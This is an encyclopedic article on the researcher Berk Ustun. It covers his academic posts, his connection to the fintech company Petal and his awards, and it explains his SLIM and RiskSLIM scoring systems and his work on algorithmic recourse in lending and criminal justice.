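# Berk Ustun: career and research from MIT scoring systems to UC San Diego

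## Berk Ustun's posts, company and awards

Berk Ustun is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute at the University of California, San Diego (UC San Diego). He studies what happens when machine learning models, which make predictions based on patterns in past cases, are used to score people. The institute's biography, *Berk Ustun*, lists medicine, consumer finance, criminal justice and the physical sciences as the fields of application.

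*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024), which Ustun co-wrote, notes that institutions often use models to decide who gets loans, job interviews and public benefits. It warns that such models use facts about applicants without regard to whether the applicants can change them. A person rejected on those facts may have no way to get a different decision, and so no access to credit or work.

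A few terms recur throughout. A feature is one recorded fact about a person, such as age, income or the number of missed payments. A classifier is a model that takes a person's features and returns one of a fixed set of answers, such as "approve" or "deny". A black-box model is one whose reasoning nobody can read from its form, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Integer programming means finding the best solution to a constrained problem in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Solving the problem with fractions and then rounding can miss that solution. If a workshop has ten hours to spend, a table takes six hours and earns $66, and a chair takes five hours and earns $50, the best plan with fractions allowed is one and two-thirds tables, for $110. Rounding down to one table earns only $66, and rounding up to two takes twelve hours. The best whole-number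 plan is two chairs and no tables, for $100.

### Education and academic posts

Ustun earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of California, Berkeley, one in operations research and one in economics. Operations research is the mathematics of making good decisions with limited money, time or staff, and integer programming is one of its standard tools. He then earned a master's in Computation for Design and Optimization and, in 2017, a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The speaker biography for *Designing for the Last Mile in Machine Learning* (2020), an online University of Chicago lecture, lists all four degrees. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin supervised his doctorate, which produced SLIM and RiskSLIM, two methods for building scoring systems. These are linear classification models with a few small whole-number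 points that a person can add up by hand.

After MIT, Ustun became a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, a unit of the engineering school that worked on computing for social good. The exact start date is uncertain, but Ustun held the post by September 24, 2017, when the center announced a prize for its new postdoc, and still held it on March 30, 2020, the date of the Chicago lecture. The center closed at the end of the 2024–2025 academic year after two decades, according to its page *Berk Ustun*.

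The abstract of that lecture shows how Ustun's work at Harvard connected to the doctoral research. It describes two "last mile" problems, which remain after somebody has built an accurate model. The first is disuse, where doctors ignore a model that could help them. Ustun's answer was the simple risk score, a scoring system whose total converts into an estimated probability, with adult ADHD screening and seizure prediction in intensive care as the examples. The second is misuse, where a model in a consumer business harms the people it is used to assess. For this Ustun proposed recourse, a person's ability to obtain a different prediction by changing features they can control. The University of Chicago biography adds that major healthcare providers were by then using Ustun's systems to screen for ADHD and to predict seizures and hospital readmissions. It names no hospitals, and speakers usually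 supply such biographies themselves.

Ustun's position at Google AI is the least documented part of the record. The Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute confirms that he held a research position at Google AI before San Diego, but gives no title or dates. *Berk Ustun*, a profile on the site me.sh, gives his title as Visiting Faculty Researcher, but its text reads as machine-written and cites no sources, so the title is plausible at best. Ustun was still at Harvard in March 2020, so he probably held the Google post between Harvard and San Diego.

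Ustun's appointment at UC San Diego had begun by 2022, when a National Academy of Sciences symposium program listed Ustun under that university. The start date is known only to within about two years. UC San Diego's *Berk Ustun*, a profile whose publication list runs to September 2026, still lists Ustun as an assistant professor in the data science institute. In 2023, Northwestern University's engineering school described the post as an assistant professorship of computer science and engineering, a department that does not appear in the title on the UC San Diego profile.

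That publication list also suggests that, outside computer science, Ustun works mostly as the methods specialist on teams of doctors or biologists. This work includes a 2016 paper on predicting sleep apnea and a 2023 risk score for death among patients in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly fails to pump enough blood. In 2024 Ustun and thirteen coauthors published guidance on clinical prediction when race may be a prognostic factor. Two large genomics papers followed in 2026, in *Nature* and *Nature Genetics*, about which stretches of DNA switch on which genes. UC San Diego compiles the list automatically and warns that it may contain errors. One listed paper, on psychiatry, dates from 2000, seventeen years before Ustun's doctorate, and almost certainly belongs to another researcher with the same surname and initial.

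### Petal

Ustun also co-founded Petal, a credit card company that started in New York in 2016. Conventional card issuers rely on credit scores, which credit bureaus compute from a person's past borrowing and repayment, so people who have never borrowed find it hard to get credit. Petal addressed this by looking at applicants' bank accounts. The newsletter Fintech Leaders' *Petal CEO/Co-Founder, Jason Gross* describes the resulting measure, the Cash Score, as based on income, savings and spending history. Lenders call the general approach cash-flow underwriting, where underwriting means deciding whether to lend to someone and on what terms.

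*David Ehrich*, the Aspen Institute's biography of a Petal co-founder, credits the company with pioneering the approach for people who lack a credit history, though it is hardly a neutral source. Beltran (2023), in *Petal Card, the fintech backed by Peter Thiel's Valar Ventures*, reported for *Fortune* that Petal had approved nearly 400,000 people for its three cards. The cards suited young people, immigrants and divorcees who had no credit history of their own. The main card, which Petal introduced in 2018, had no fees. Petal 1, from 2020, charged for missed payments and bounced checks, and a version that followed in 2022 cost $59 a year.

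Ustun's role at Petal is unclear. The Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute states that Ustun co-founded the company but gives no further detail. The investment platform MicroVentures names three co-founders, Jason Gross, Jack Arenas and Andrew Endicott, and Ustun is not among them. This is weak evidence that Ustun was not a co-founder, because the names come from a list of the management team, which would leave out a founder with no management job. The list also omits Ehrich, whom the Aspen Institute calls a co-founder. Ustun most likely helped to start the company but did not run it. The website me.sh, a poor source, describes Ustun as a technical advisor to Petal, which would fit. Whether Ustun designed any part of the Cash Score is unknown.

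Petal did not survive as an independent company. An outside bank, WebBank, issued its cards, and Petal borrowed the money it lent to cardholders, so its borrowing costs rose when interest rates did. Petal had raised more than $300 million in equity and over $680 million in debt, and in January 2022 it was valued at $800 million. In May 2023 it reported more than $80 million in annualized revenue for the previous year, expected to reach profitability by 2024, and spun off its data business, Prism Data. In June it cut a fifth of its staff in its second round of layoffs in two years. By November, Beltran reported, it had hired Goldman Sachs to look for a buyer.

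The buyer was Empower Finance, a San Francisco company that sells cash advances and lines of credit to people whom banks serve badly. Beltran (2024), in *Once valued at $800 million, Petal began looking for buyers last year*, covered the announcement on April 9, 2024. The two companies did not disclose the price, but several venture and banking executives thought it was small. About 80 employees were to join Empower, which planned to absorb Petal instead of running it as a separate division. Little of this is evidence against lending based on bank-account data. The reporting attributes Petal's trouble to the cost of capital and contains no figures on how many cardholders failed to repay, which would be needed to judge the underwriting model.

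### Awards

Ustun's awards are all for his doctoral work or its medical use. They come from the Institute for Operations Research and the Management Sciences (INFORMS), the main professional society in that field.

In September 2017 Ustun won the INFORMS Computing Society's student paper prize for "Optimized Risk Scores", the paper on RiskSLIM. The society gives the prize each year to the best paper on computing and operations research by a student author, according to Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society's *Postdoc Berk Ustun wins 2017 INFORMS Computing Society Best Student Paper Prize* (2017). Ustun's whole PhD thesis was also a finalist that year for the Daniel H. Wagner Prize, according to the center's *Postdoc Berk Ustun's PhD Thesis is Finalist for Wagner Prize*. The Wagner Prize rewards operations research in practice more than in theory.

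Ustun was on the team that won the 2019 Innovative Applications in Analytics Award for "The Transparent Machine Learning Models for Predicting Seizures in ICU Patients from cEEG Signals". (A cEEG is a continuous recording of the brain's electrical activity.) The other members named in INFORMS's *Society presents 2019 Innovative Applications in Analytics Award* (2019) were Rudin, by then at Duke University; the neurologist Aaron Struck of the University of Wisconsin; and Brandon Westover of Massachusetts General Hospital. The award is for combining known kinds of analysis in a new way to get a useful result, so it is evidence of the seizure score's value as an application.

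The University of Chicago biography says Ustun won this award in 2016 as well as 2019, but INFORMS's list of his honors, *Berk Ustun*, includes only the 2019 award and the two from 2017. INFORMS gives the award and should know who won it, and its list includes the 2019 team win, so it doesn't simply leave out shared prizes. The biography also gets the award's name wrong, with "Informative" for "Innovative". Still, such a list can miss a team member, so the 2016 win is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

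### Grants and service

Ustun won his best-documented grant with Lily Weng, a colleague at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute. In February 2024 the institute announced that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, had awarded them $1.2 million. The money came through NSF's Medium program for a project called "Foundations of Recourse Verification in Machine Learning", according to the institute's *Lily Weng and Berk Ustun Receive $1.2M Grant to Advance Safety* (2024). Recourse verification tests whether a model gives people predictions that nothing they do can change. Weng and Ustun hoped that the results would inform consumer-protection rules.

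Ustun's role in three larger programs is less certain because the available announcements don't describe it. In 2021 NSF and Amazon funded eleven projects on fairness in AI. One of them, "Foundations of Fair AI in Medicine", looks for patient attributes, such as age or weight, that may lead a model to perform poorly for particular groups. Ustun does research on similar subjects, but NSF did not name the investigators when it listed the projects.

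The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds an ethics group within Bridge2AI, its program to create data sets for medical AI. NIH's *Ethics Core (FABRIC)* (2022) records $543,010 for UC San Diego in 2022. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC, 2022) named four leaders for the group, and the only one from San Diego is Camille Nebeker, a public health researcher. Ustun may have worked under the award without leading it.

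The newest of the three is ARIA, an institute for research on AI assistants, with a focus on mental and behavioral health. Brown University hosts it on a five-year, $20 million NSF grant and lists UC San Diego as a partner (Brown University, 2025). The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health at Dartmouth lists Ellie Pavlick and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, both of Brown, as the principal investigators.

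The National Academy of Sciences' *2022 U.S. Kavli Frontiers of Science* lists Ustun as a speaker in a session on fairness and reproducibility, with a talk titled "Epistemic Limits of the Modern Prediction Machine". A committee of academy members chooses the participants in these symposia, who are scientists aged 45 or younger, for work they have already done. The academy names those who attend Kavli Fellows, a title that does not come with a research grant.

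In 2023 Ustun was a program co-chair of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and others discuss the social effects of automated systems. The other co-chairs were the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Examining Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Socio-Technical Systems*, Hullman's duties were to oversee the review and acceptance of papers and to draw up the program for the four-day conference in Chicago.

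## Scoring systems: the doctoral work with Cynthia Rudin at MIT

Rudin supervised Ustun's doctoral thesis, *Simple linear classifiers via discrete optimization* (2017). In it, Ustun observed that people usually build scoring systems from a mixture of statistics, rules of thumb and expert judgment, which often reduces accuracy. SLIM and RiskSLIM instead search for the best possible points. SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model) gives a yes-or-no answer, while RiskSLIM produces risk scores. An early version of SLIM appeared in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems* (2013).

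### CHADS2 and the trouble with rounding

The CHADS2 scoring system estimates the risk of a stroke within a year for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A doctor gives the patient one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke". A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for a score of 0 to 18.2% for a score of 6. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke scores 4, which means a risk of 8.5%. In *Optimized Scoring Systems*, Rudin and Ustun call CHADS2 arguably the most widely used predictive model in medicine.

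Ustun and Rudin (2015) report in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* that a panel of physicians set the points for CHADS2 by agreement. Other scoring systems start from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It gives each feature a weight, adds up a person's weights into a total *s*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are usually awkward decimals, so the designers of SAPS II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care, multiplied theirs by ten and rounded them.

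Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can badly distort its risk estimates. Suppose a regression gives three features a weight of 0.4 each and a fourth a weight of 1.6. A person with only the first three features has a total of 1.2 and a risk of 77%. Rounding turns each 0.4 into 0, which changes the person's risk to 50%. A designer could instead scale up the weights until the largest is 5 and then round. Each 0.4 then becomes 1, but the person's total rises to 3 and the risk to 95%.

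### SLIM: counting errors

SLIM avoids rounding by considering only whole-number points from the start, usually between −10 and 10. Among all scoring systems of that kind, it looks for the one with the lowest value of:

(share of training cases misclassified) + C₀ × (number of features used) + ε × (sum of the points, ignoring minus signs)

The number C₀ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter list. With 1,000 training cases and a C₀ of 0.0015, SLIM drops a feature if that causes one more error, but not if it causes two. The number ε is so small that it only breaks ties, making SLIM choose points of 1, 1 and 2 over points of 10, 10 and 20, which can produce the same predictions.

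Error counts are hard to minimize because a small change in the points usually changes no predictions, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. Ustun and Rudin turned the task into an integer program. Each training case gets a 0-or-1 variable, and a constraint forces it to 1 whenever the points misclassify that case. Similar variables record which features are in use. Standard commercial software then searches for the best combination.

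Users can add their own constraints. A doctor might insist on at most five features, or rule out a model in which high blood pressure lowers a patient's risk. Users can also limit particular kinds of error. For example, a clinic might tolerate a model that wrongly flags up to 20% of negative cases (the false positive rate). SLIM then looks for the model that flags the largest share of positive cases (the true positive rate) within that limit. Most other methods can only reach such a target by trial and error.

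### RiskSLIM: estimating a probability

SLIM's answers do not distinguish a borderline case from a clear one. RiskSLIM does, because it replaces the error count with the logistic loss, the same measure of fit that logistic regression uses. It minimizes:

(average logistic loss) + C₀ × (number of features used)

The logistic loss for one case is log(1 + e^(−s)) if the event happened and log(1 + e^s) if it did not. The lower the probability the model gave to what happened, the larger the loss. For a predicted risk of 88.1%, the loss is 0.13 if the event happens and 2.13 if it does not.

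Minimizing this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, meaning that the predicted risks match how often the event happens. If 100 people have a predicted risk of 88.1% and the event happens to 80 of them, the gap is 8.1 percentage points. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), Ustun and Rudin averaged these gaps over everyone in the data to get a calibration error. They also reported the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks people. If each person who experienced the event is paired with each person who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the first person has the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

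Neither measure is enough alone. When Ustun and Rudin rounded the coefficients of a regression that predicted which bank clients would respond to a marketing call, the model lost every feature and gave every client the same risk of 11.9%, so it could not tell clients apart. Its calibration error on the training data was still only 0.6%, the lowest of any method, because 11.3% of clients did respond.

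Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with several rounding methods on six public data sets, allowing at most five features. RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six and the best AUC on five. On data about released prisoners, simple rounding left only one feature and gave an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.70 for RiskSLIM. Scaling before rounding gave an AUC of 0.69 but a calibration error of 24%, ten times RiskSLIM's. A more careful method, which rounded 1,100 different regressions, adjusted the points of each one and kept the best result, had a lower calibration error than RiskSLIM on the prisoner data but a slightly worse AUC. RiskSLIM's exact search therefore has a modest advantage over good rounding when the only constraint is a short list of features.

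### The search and its certificate

Integer programming software works best with straight lines, but the logistic loss is a curve. A standard remedy is a cutting-plane algorithm, which approximates the curve with straight lines that touch it from below. The algorithm finds the best whole-number points for the approximation, adds another line at that solution, and repeats. Because the lines never rise above the curve, the best value for the approximation is a lower bound on the true optimum. The loss of the best scoring system found so far is an upper bound, and the search ends when the two bounds meet.

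The lower bound is valid only if the software completely solves each approximate problem, but every new line makes the next problem harder. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the standard algorithm stalled in its 86th round and still had only a poor scoring system after six hours.

Ustun and Rudin's lattice cutting-plane algorithm runs a single search that keeps splitting the possible points into smaller regions, without waiting for a complete whole-number solution. Within each region it allows fractions, which makes the problem easy. If the best fractional answer is worse than a scoring system already found, the algorithm discards the region. If the best answer contains only whole numbers, the algorithm adds a line at that point. The remaining regions supply the lower bound. On the same artificial data, this method came within 10% of the optimum in 9 minutes and found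 the optimum in just under four hours.

When the gap between the bounds reaches zero, the user has a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other scoring system under the same constraints has a lower objective value on the training data. If a certified scoring system performs badly, searching for longer will not help, and the user must relax the constraints or find better data. The certificate does not guarantee performance on new cases, although models this simple usually do about as well on new data as on old. With a 20-minute limit, RiskSLIM certified its answer on two of the six public data sets. The remaining gap was 3.9% on the prisoner data and 27.8% on a set of spam emails.

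### A worked example: predicting rearrest

The prisoner data come from the US Department of Justice, which followed people released from prisons in 15 states in 1994. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, used records on 33,796 of them to predict arrest within three years. They described each prisoner with 48 yes-or-no features, mostly about age and criminal history. Race was not among them. The two methods produced these scoring systems:

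| Feature | SLIM points | RiskSLIM points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 | 1 |
| At least two prior arrests | – | 1 |
| At least five prior arrests | 2 | 1 |
| Prior arrest for a misdemeanor | 1 | – |
| Prior arrest under a local ordinance | – | 1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 | – |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | −1 |

SLIM predicts arrest if the score is above 1. A 22-year-old with six prior arrests and no other listed item scores 4, so SLIM predicts arrest. The same person scores 3 under RiskSLIM, a risk of 88.1%, because six arrests earn both of the points for prior arrests. A 45-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for a misdemeanor or under a local ordinance, scores −1 under SLIM, which predicts no arrest. Under RiskSLIM, this person scores 0, a risk of 26.9%. RiskSLIM's estimates are coarse because each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7, and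 the table contains only six possible risks, from 11.9% to 95.3%.

Among prisoners whose records were not used to build it, the SLIM model correctly flagged 76.6% of those who were arrested again within three years (the true positive rate) and wrongly flagged 44.5% of those who were not (the false positive rate). Since 59% of the prisoners had a new arrest in that time, about 68% of SLIM's predictions were right, compared with 59% for a rule that predicts arrest for everyone. Zeng and colleagues suggested using such models for screening, and noted that sentencing calls for a low false positive rate. The RiskSLIM model had an AUC of 0.697, and the software fitted it to 22,530 records in 20 minutes.

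Later work suggests that the points do not depend much on which prisoners are in the data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) applied RiskSLIM to records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida. It used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and builds five models, each leaving out a different part for testing. For drug and violent crimes within two years in Kentucky, all five models were identical. But any two models shared three-quarters of their training data, so some agreement was likely.

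### Sleep apnea, seizures and ADHD

Ustun and Rudin's first large medical study was on obstructive sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They worked with Brandon Westover and Matt Bianchi of Massachusetts General Hospital, using records of 1,922 adults who had spent a night in its sleep laboratory between 2009 and 2013. The physicians wanted a model with about five features, a false positive rate of at most 20% and no points that contradicted medical knowledge.

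The SLIM model adds four points for an age of 60 or more, four for high blood pressure, two for a body mass index of at least 30 and two more for one of at least 40. It subtracts six points for women and predicts apnea if the score is above 1. Any one of the positive items is therefore enough to flag a man, while a woman needs at least eight points from them. In cross-validation, the model's true positive rate was 61.4% and its false positive rate was 20.9%, slightly over the limit. STOP-BANG, an existing questionnaire, had a higher true positive rate of 83.6%, but its false positive rate was 43.6%.

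Rudin and Ustun found that symptoms patients report, such as snoring and gasping, added almost nothing to what was already in their medical records, so a hospital could screen people automatically. They also found that ordinary methods rarely produced models that met the physicians' constraints. Only 1% of 975,000 versions of one common type of regression met them all, and none of the decision trees did. Rudin and Ustun estimated that national screening would cost $1.6 billion in a year and save $5.9 billion through fewer car accidents. The evidence for this estimate is much weaker, because they treated patients at one hospital's sleep laboratory as typical of everyone at risk in the United States.

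The seizure project required stricter calibration because doctors choose treatments according to the risk. With Westover and Aaron Struck, Ustun and Rudin used 5,427 recordings of brain activity from patients in intensive care to predict seizures within the next 24 hours. In one account, Rudin and Ustun name three hospitals and say that 13.5% of the cases involved seizures, but their technical paper on RiskSLIM gives 41 hospitals and 12.5%.

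The result was 2HELPS2B, whose name is also a memory aid for its six items:

- 2H: a listed brain-wave pattern with a frequency above 2 hertz (1 point)
- E: epileptiform discharges, spikes typical of epilepsy (1 point)
- L: any of three particular patterns, including lateralized periodic discharges, which repeat on one side of the brain (1 point)
- P: "plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern (1 point)
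- S: any earlier seizure (1 point)
- 2B: brief rhythmic discharges (2 points)

A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a score of 3 means 50%. The AUC was 0.819 and the calibration error was 2.7%. The physicians then asked for a version with at most four features and several other restrictions. RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801 and certified it as optimal, while the best rounding method reached only 0.754. This comparison is the clearest evidence for exact search, whose advantage over rounding grew once the constraints became complicated.

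Other researchers have since validated 2HELPS2B as a predictor of seizures, including seizures without visible convulsions, in critically ill and brain-injured patients, according to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*. Patients with higher scores were more likely to have a seizure soon. Researchers have also begun to study the score for other purposes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, a study of past records from several hospitals, compared patients' scores with whether they regained consciousness and whether they died in the hospital.

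Ustun worked on a screening scale for adult ADHD with a team that included the sociologist Ronald Kessler and the psychiatrist Lenard Adler. An earlier scale by Kessler and colleagues, from 2005, gave its items equal weight. For the new scale, the team used RiskSLIM to choose points for six self-report questions, such as how often people leave their seat in meetings. They fitted the scale to clinicians' diagnoses under DSM-5, the current American manual of mental disorders, and published it in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2017.

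A separate team used SLIM to score a test for dementia and other cognitive impairment, in which patients draw a clock with a digital pen. Rudin and Ustun, who describe the project as joint work, report that it won the 2016 Innovative Applications in Analytics Award. This is probably why the University of Chicago biography credits Ustun with a win that year.

### The case against black-box models

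Rudin and Ustun used these results to argue that medicine and criminal justice may not need black-box models. Their main target was COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts and parole boards use to predict reoffending. Its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin and Ustun cite Glen Rodriguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record who was denied parole because of an incorrectly calculated COMPAS score and had little means to challenge it. If a model that fits on an index card predicts equally well, COMPAS offers no gain in accuracy that might justify this secrecy.

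Rudin and Ustun had a general reason to expect simple, accurate models to exist. The statistician Leo Breiman had pointed out that many different models often predict almost equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin and Ustun saw no reason why all of these models should be complicated. They also argued that failing to find a simple model with an old decision-tree algorithm proves little, because the algorithm doesn't attempt an exact search. Ustun later studied predictive multiplicity, a consequence of the Rashomon effect.

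Some criminologists disagreed about the accuracy of simple models. Richard Berk and Justin Bleich argued in 2013 that modern machine learning predicts crime substantially better than traditional statistics. Zeng and colleagues tested the question by comparing SLIM with eight other methods on six kinds of arrest:

| Arrest within three years for | Share of prisoners | SLIM's AUC | Best AUC among the other methods |
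|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Drug crime | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

For the common outcomes, the results support Rudin and Ustun. SLIM was clearly worse for fatal violence, but the test data contained only about 80 such cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison may have favored simple models by reducing everything to yes-or-no features. When Zeng and colleagues restored the original numbers, most results barely changed, but one black-box method improved by 7.7% on fatal violence.

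The argument also may not extend far beyond data that fit in a table. All of these studies used features that somebody had already named and recorded. With 2HELPS2B, for example, highly trained neurologists identify the patterns in the brain waves, and the scoring system only adds up what they find. A model that works directly from a raw recording or an X-ray has to identify the patterns too, and these studies contain no evidence that a short list of points could do that. Rudin and Ustun limited their conclusion to applications like the ones they had studied, where it is much better supported.

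A more serious problem for the recidivism models is that arrest is not the same as reoffending. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and others live where police make more arrests for the same behavior. RiskSLIM's table, for example, gives a point for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, the same as for being under 25. Local ordinances often cover minor offenses, for which officers have wide discretion over whether to arrest anyone, so the point may partly reflect how police treated the person. Leaving race out of the features does not solve this, because arrest records can reflect the same differences in treatment. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the data also lacked employment history and had almost nothing on education.

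The best reply is that a scoring system at least exposes the problem. A judge can see the point it adds for local ordinances and object to it, and a designer can forbid that point and measure how much accuracy is lost. An outsider can do neither with a secret model. But even a simple model that predicted arrest perfectly would not measure crime, and better optimization cannot change that.

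## Recourse, conflicting models and group fairness: the Harvard years

At Harvard, Ustun turned from helping doctors adopt models to protecting the people the models score. The University of Chicago abstract for the 2020 "last mile" talk describes the harm to these people as a violation of their "right to autonomy". Ustun responded by checking whether models give rejected people recourse, without interfering in how companies build the models.

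A simple model does not guarantee recourse. With the rearrest scoring systems from the MIT years, a prisoner can check how the score was calculated but has no way to lower it, because the systems use only age and past arrests.

### The cheapest way to reverse a denial

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun, Alexander Spangher (University of Southern California) and Yang Liu (University of California, Santa Cruz) formulated recourse as a mathematical problem. Their method applies to linear classifiers, such as scoring systems and logistic regressions with a cutoff.

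For each rejected person, the user of the method describes an action set, which contains all the changes to that person's features that are possible. Age cannot fall. A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can go from five credit cards to three but not to half a card. Each action also has a cost, a number that represents how difficult it is. The problem is then to:

minimize cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = "approve" and a ∈ A(x)

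Here x stands for the person's current features, a for the changes, f for the model and A(x) for the action set.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 10 points, and an applicant with 7 points could make the following changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Possible change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income from $40,000 to $50,000 | 2 | 30 |
| Close one credit card | 1 | 5 |
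| Close two credit cards | 2 | 10 |
| Open a savings account | 2 | 15 |

No single change adds the three missing points. The lowest-cost combination, opening a savings account and closing one card, has a cost of 20. A second applicant has the same record except for an old loan default, for which the model subtracts four points. This applicant starts with 3 points and can gain at most 6, so no possible action leads to approval.

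An integer program can solve the same problem for larger models. It has a 0-or-1 variable for each possible change, allows at most one change per feature, and requires the changes to gain enough points to cover the shortfall. The software either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The program considers only a grid of values for features such as income. If the grid includes both ends of the possible range, the program will find recourse whenever it exists, because a linear total is highest at one end or the other.

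The program can also exclude the combination of features it has just found and search again. In the invented example, the next option would be to get a raise and close one card, at a cost of 35. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of options a flipset. They proposed adding flipsets to the notices that US law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants, which state the main reasons for a denial.

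### Who lacked recourse in the credit experiments

Ustun and colleagues tested credit models on three public data sets. They measured how far people had to move relative to the rest of the population. A distance of 0.25 means a person must move at least one feature by 25 percentile points, for example from the middle of the income distribution to the top quarter.

With data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a logistic regression, each with a different penalty for using many features. The penalty hardly affected the error rate. With small penalties, everyone had recourse. Larger penalties removed features that people could change, which left some customers without recourse and nearly doubled the median difficulty of recourse for the others, from 0.20 to 0.39. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore leave people without recourse for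 almost no gain in accuracy. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggested replacing it with one for *recent* defaults.

Another experiment concerned young adults, who are scarce in lenders' data because they often lack the credit history to get loans. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people minus the 14,380 who were under 35. Both models approved 10% of applicants and had the same action sets and cost measure. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the full model and 0.66 under the other. This is the most convincing of the results because only the missing young people can explain the gap.

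The last experiment used 1,000 loan applicants and a model that did not include gender. The difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risks. The sample is too small to show how large such gaps usually are.

All these results depend on assumptions about what people can change. In the experiment on young adults, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable. One flipset for a 28-year-old included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which might help change the model's prediction but is terrible advice.

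### Objections to recourse

Recourse differs from a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have led to a different prediction, whether or not the person can make that change. "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" is a counterfactual explanation that offers no recourse. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and said that the change should ideally be as small as possible. The integer program can prove that a person has no options, but a search for counterfactual explanations that finds nothing useful does not prove this.

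Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, objected that features do not correspond neatly to actions. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job gains income but resets their length of employment to zero, and may still be rejected. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both, and may need less extra income than the explanation stated. Barocas and colleagues also found it paradoxical that lenders would decide which changes are best for an applicant in the name of that applicant's autonomy. A lender could make better choices by learning more about the applicant's life, but the applicant would lose privacy.

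Users of the integer program can answer part of this objection by adding rules that link features and asking experts how difficult each change is. A flipset also gives the applicant a choice, but both groups of researchers acknowledged that longer lists make it easier for outsiders to reconstruct a secret model. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) returns to what each individual, rather than people in general, can change.

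These criticisms weaken the advice more than they weaken a proof that somebody has no recourse. If the action set includes everything a person could bring about, including side effects, then mistakes about cost do not affect the proof, and removing unrealistic actions cannot create a new route to approval. Ustun later concentrated on such proofs at UC San Diego.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that recourse requires knowledge of cause and effect, because changing one feature can change others. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by a certain amount. If an applicant is $5,000 short, a raise of $5,000 seems to be enough. But if the applicant spends half of any extra income, the raise must be $10,000, and if the applicant spends all of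 it, no raise will work. (The dollar amounts are added here for illustration.)

Ustun and colleagues had noticed that an action might win approval without making the person any more able to repay, leading to a loan that ends in default. They suggested keeping only the actions that were likely to improve repayment too, and noted that causal models would naturally identify these. But some causal methods need a complete account of how every feature affects the others, which lenders rarely have. The method of Plečko and colleagues needs only a diagram of which features affect which, along with data and some further assumptions. It also allows for luck. For example, a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and tries again may have slept better or worse the second time, so the same advice can succeed for one student and fail for another.

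Advice can also go out of date. Ustun and colleagues defined recourse for a fixed model, but an applicant may need months to raise a credit score by 50 points, and the lender may have updated the model by then. One remedy is to recommend larger changes that would probably still satisfy an updated model. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) tested this remedy on 39 data sets and found that it pushes people toward the behavior of the majority and can widen gaps between groups. They proposed that lenders share the burden. A lender with several equally good updated models can choose one under which its earlier advice still works.

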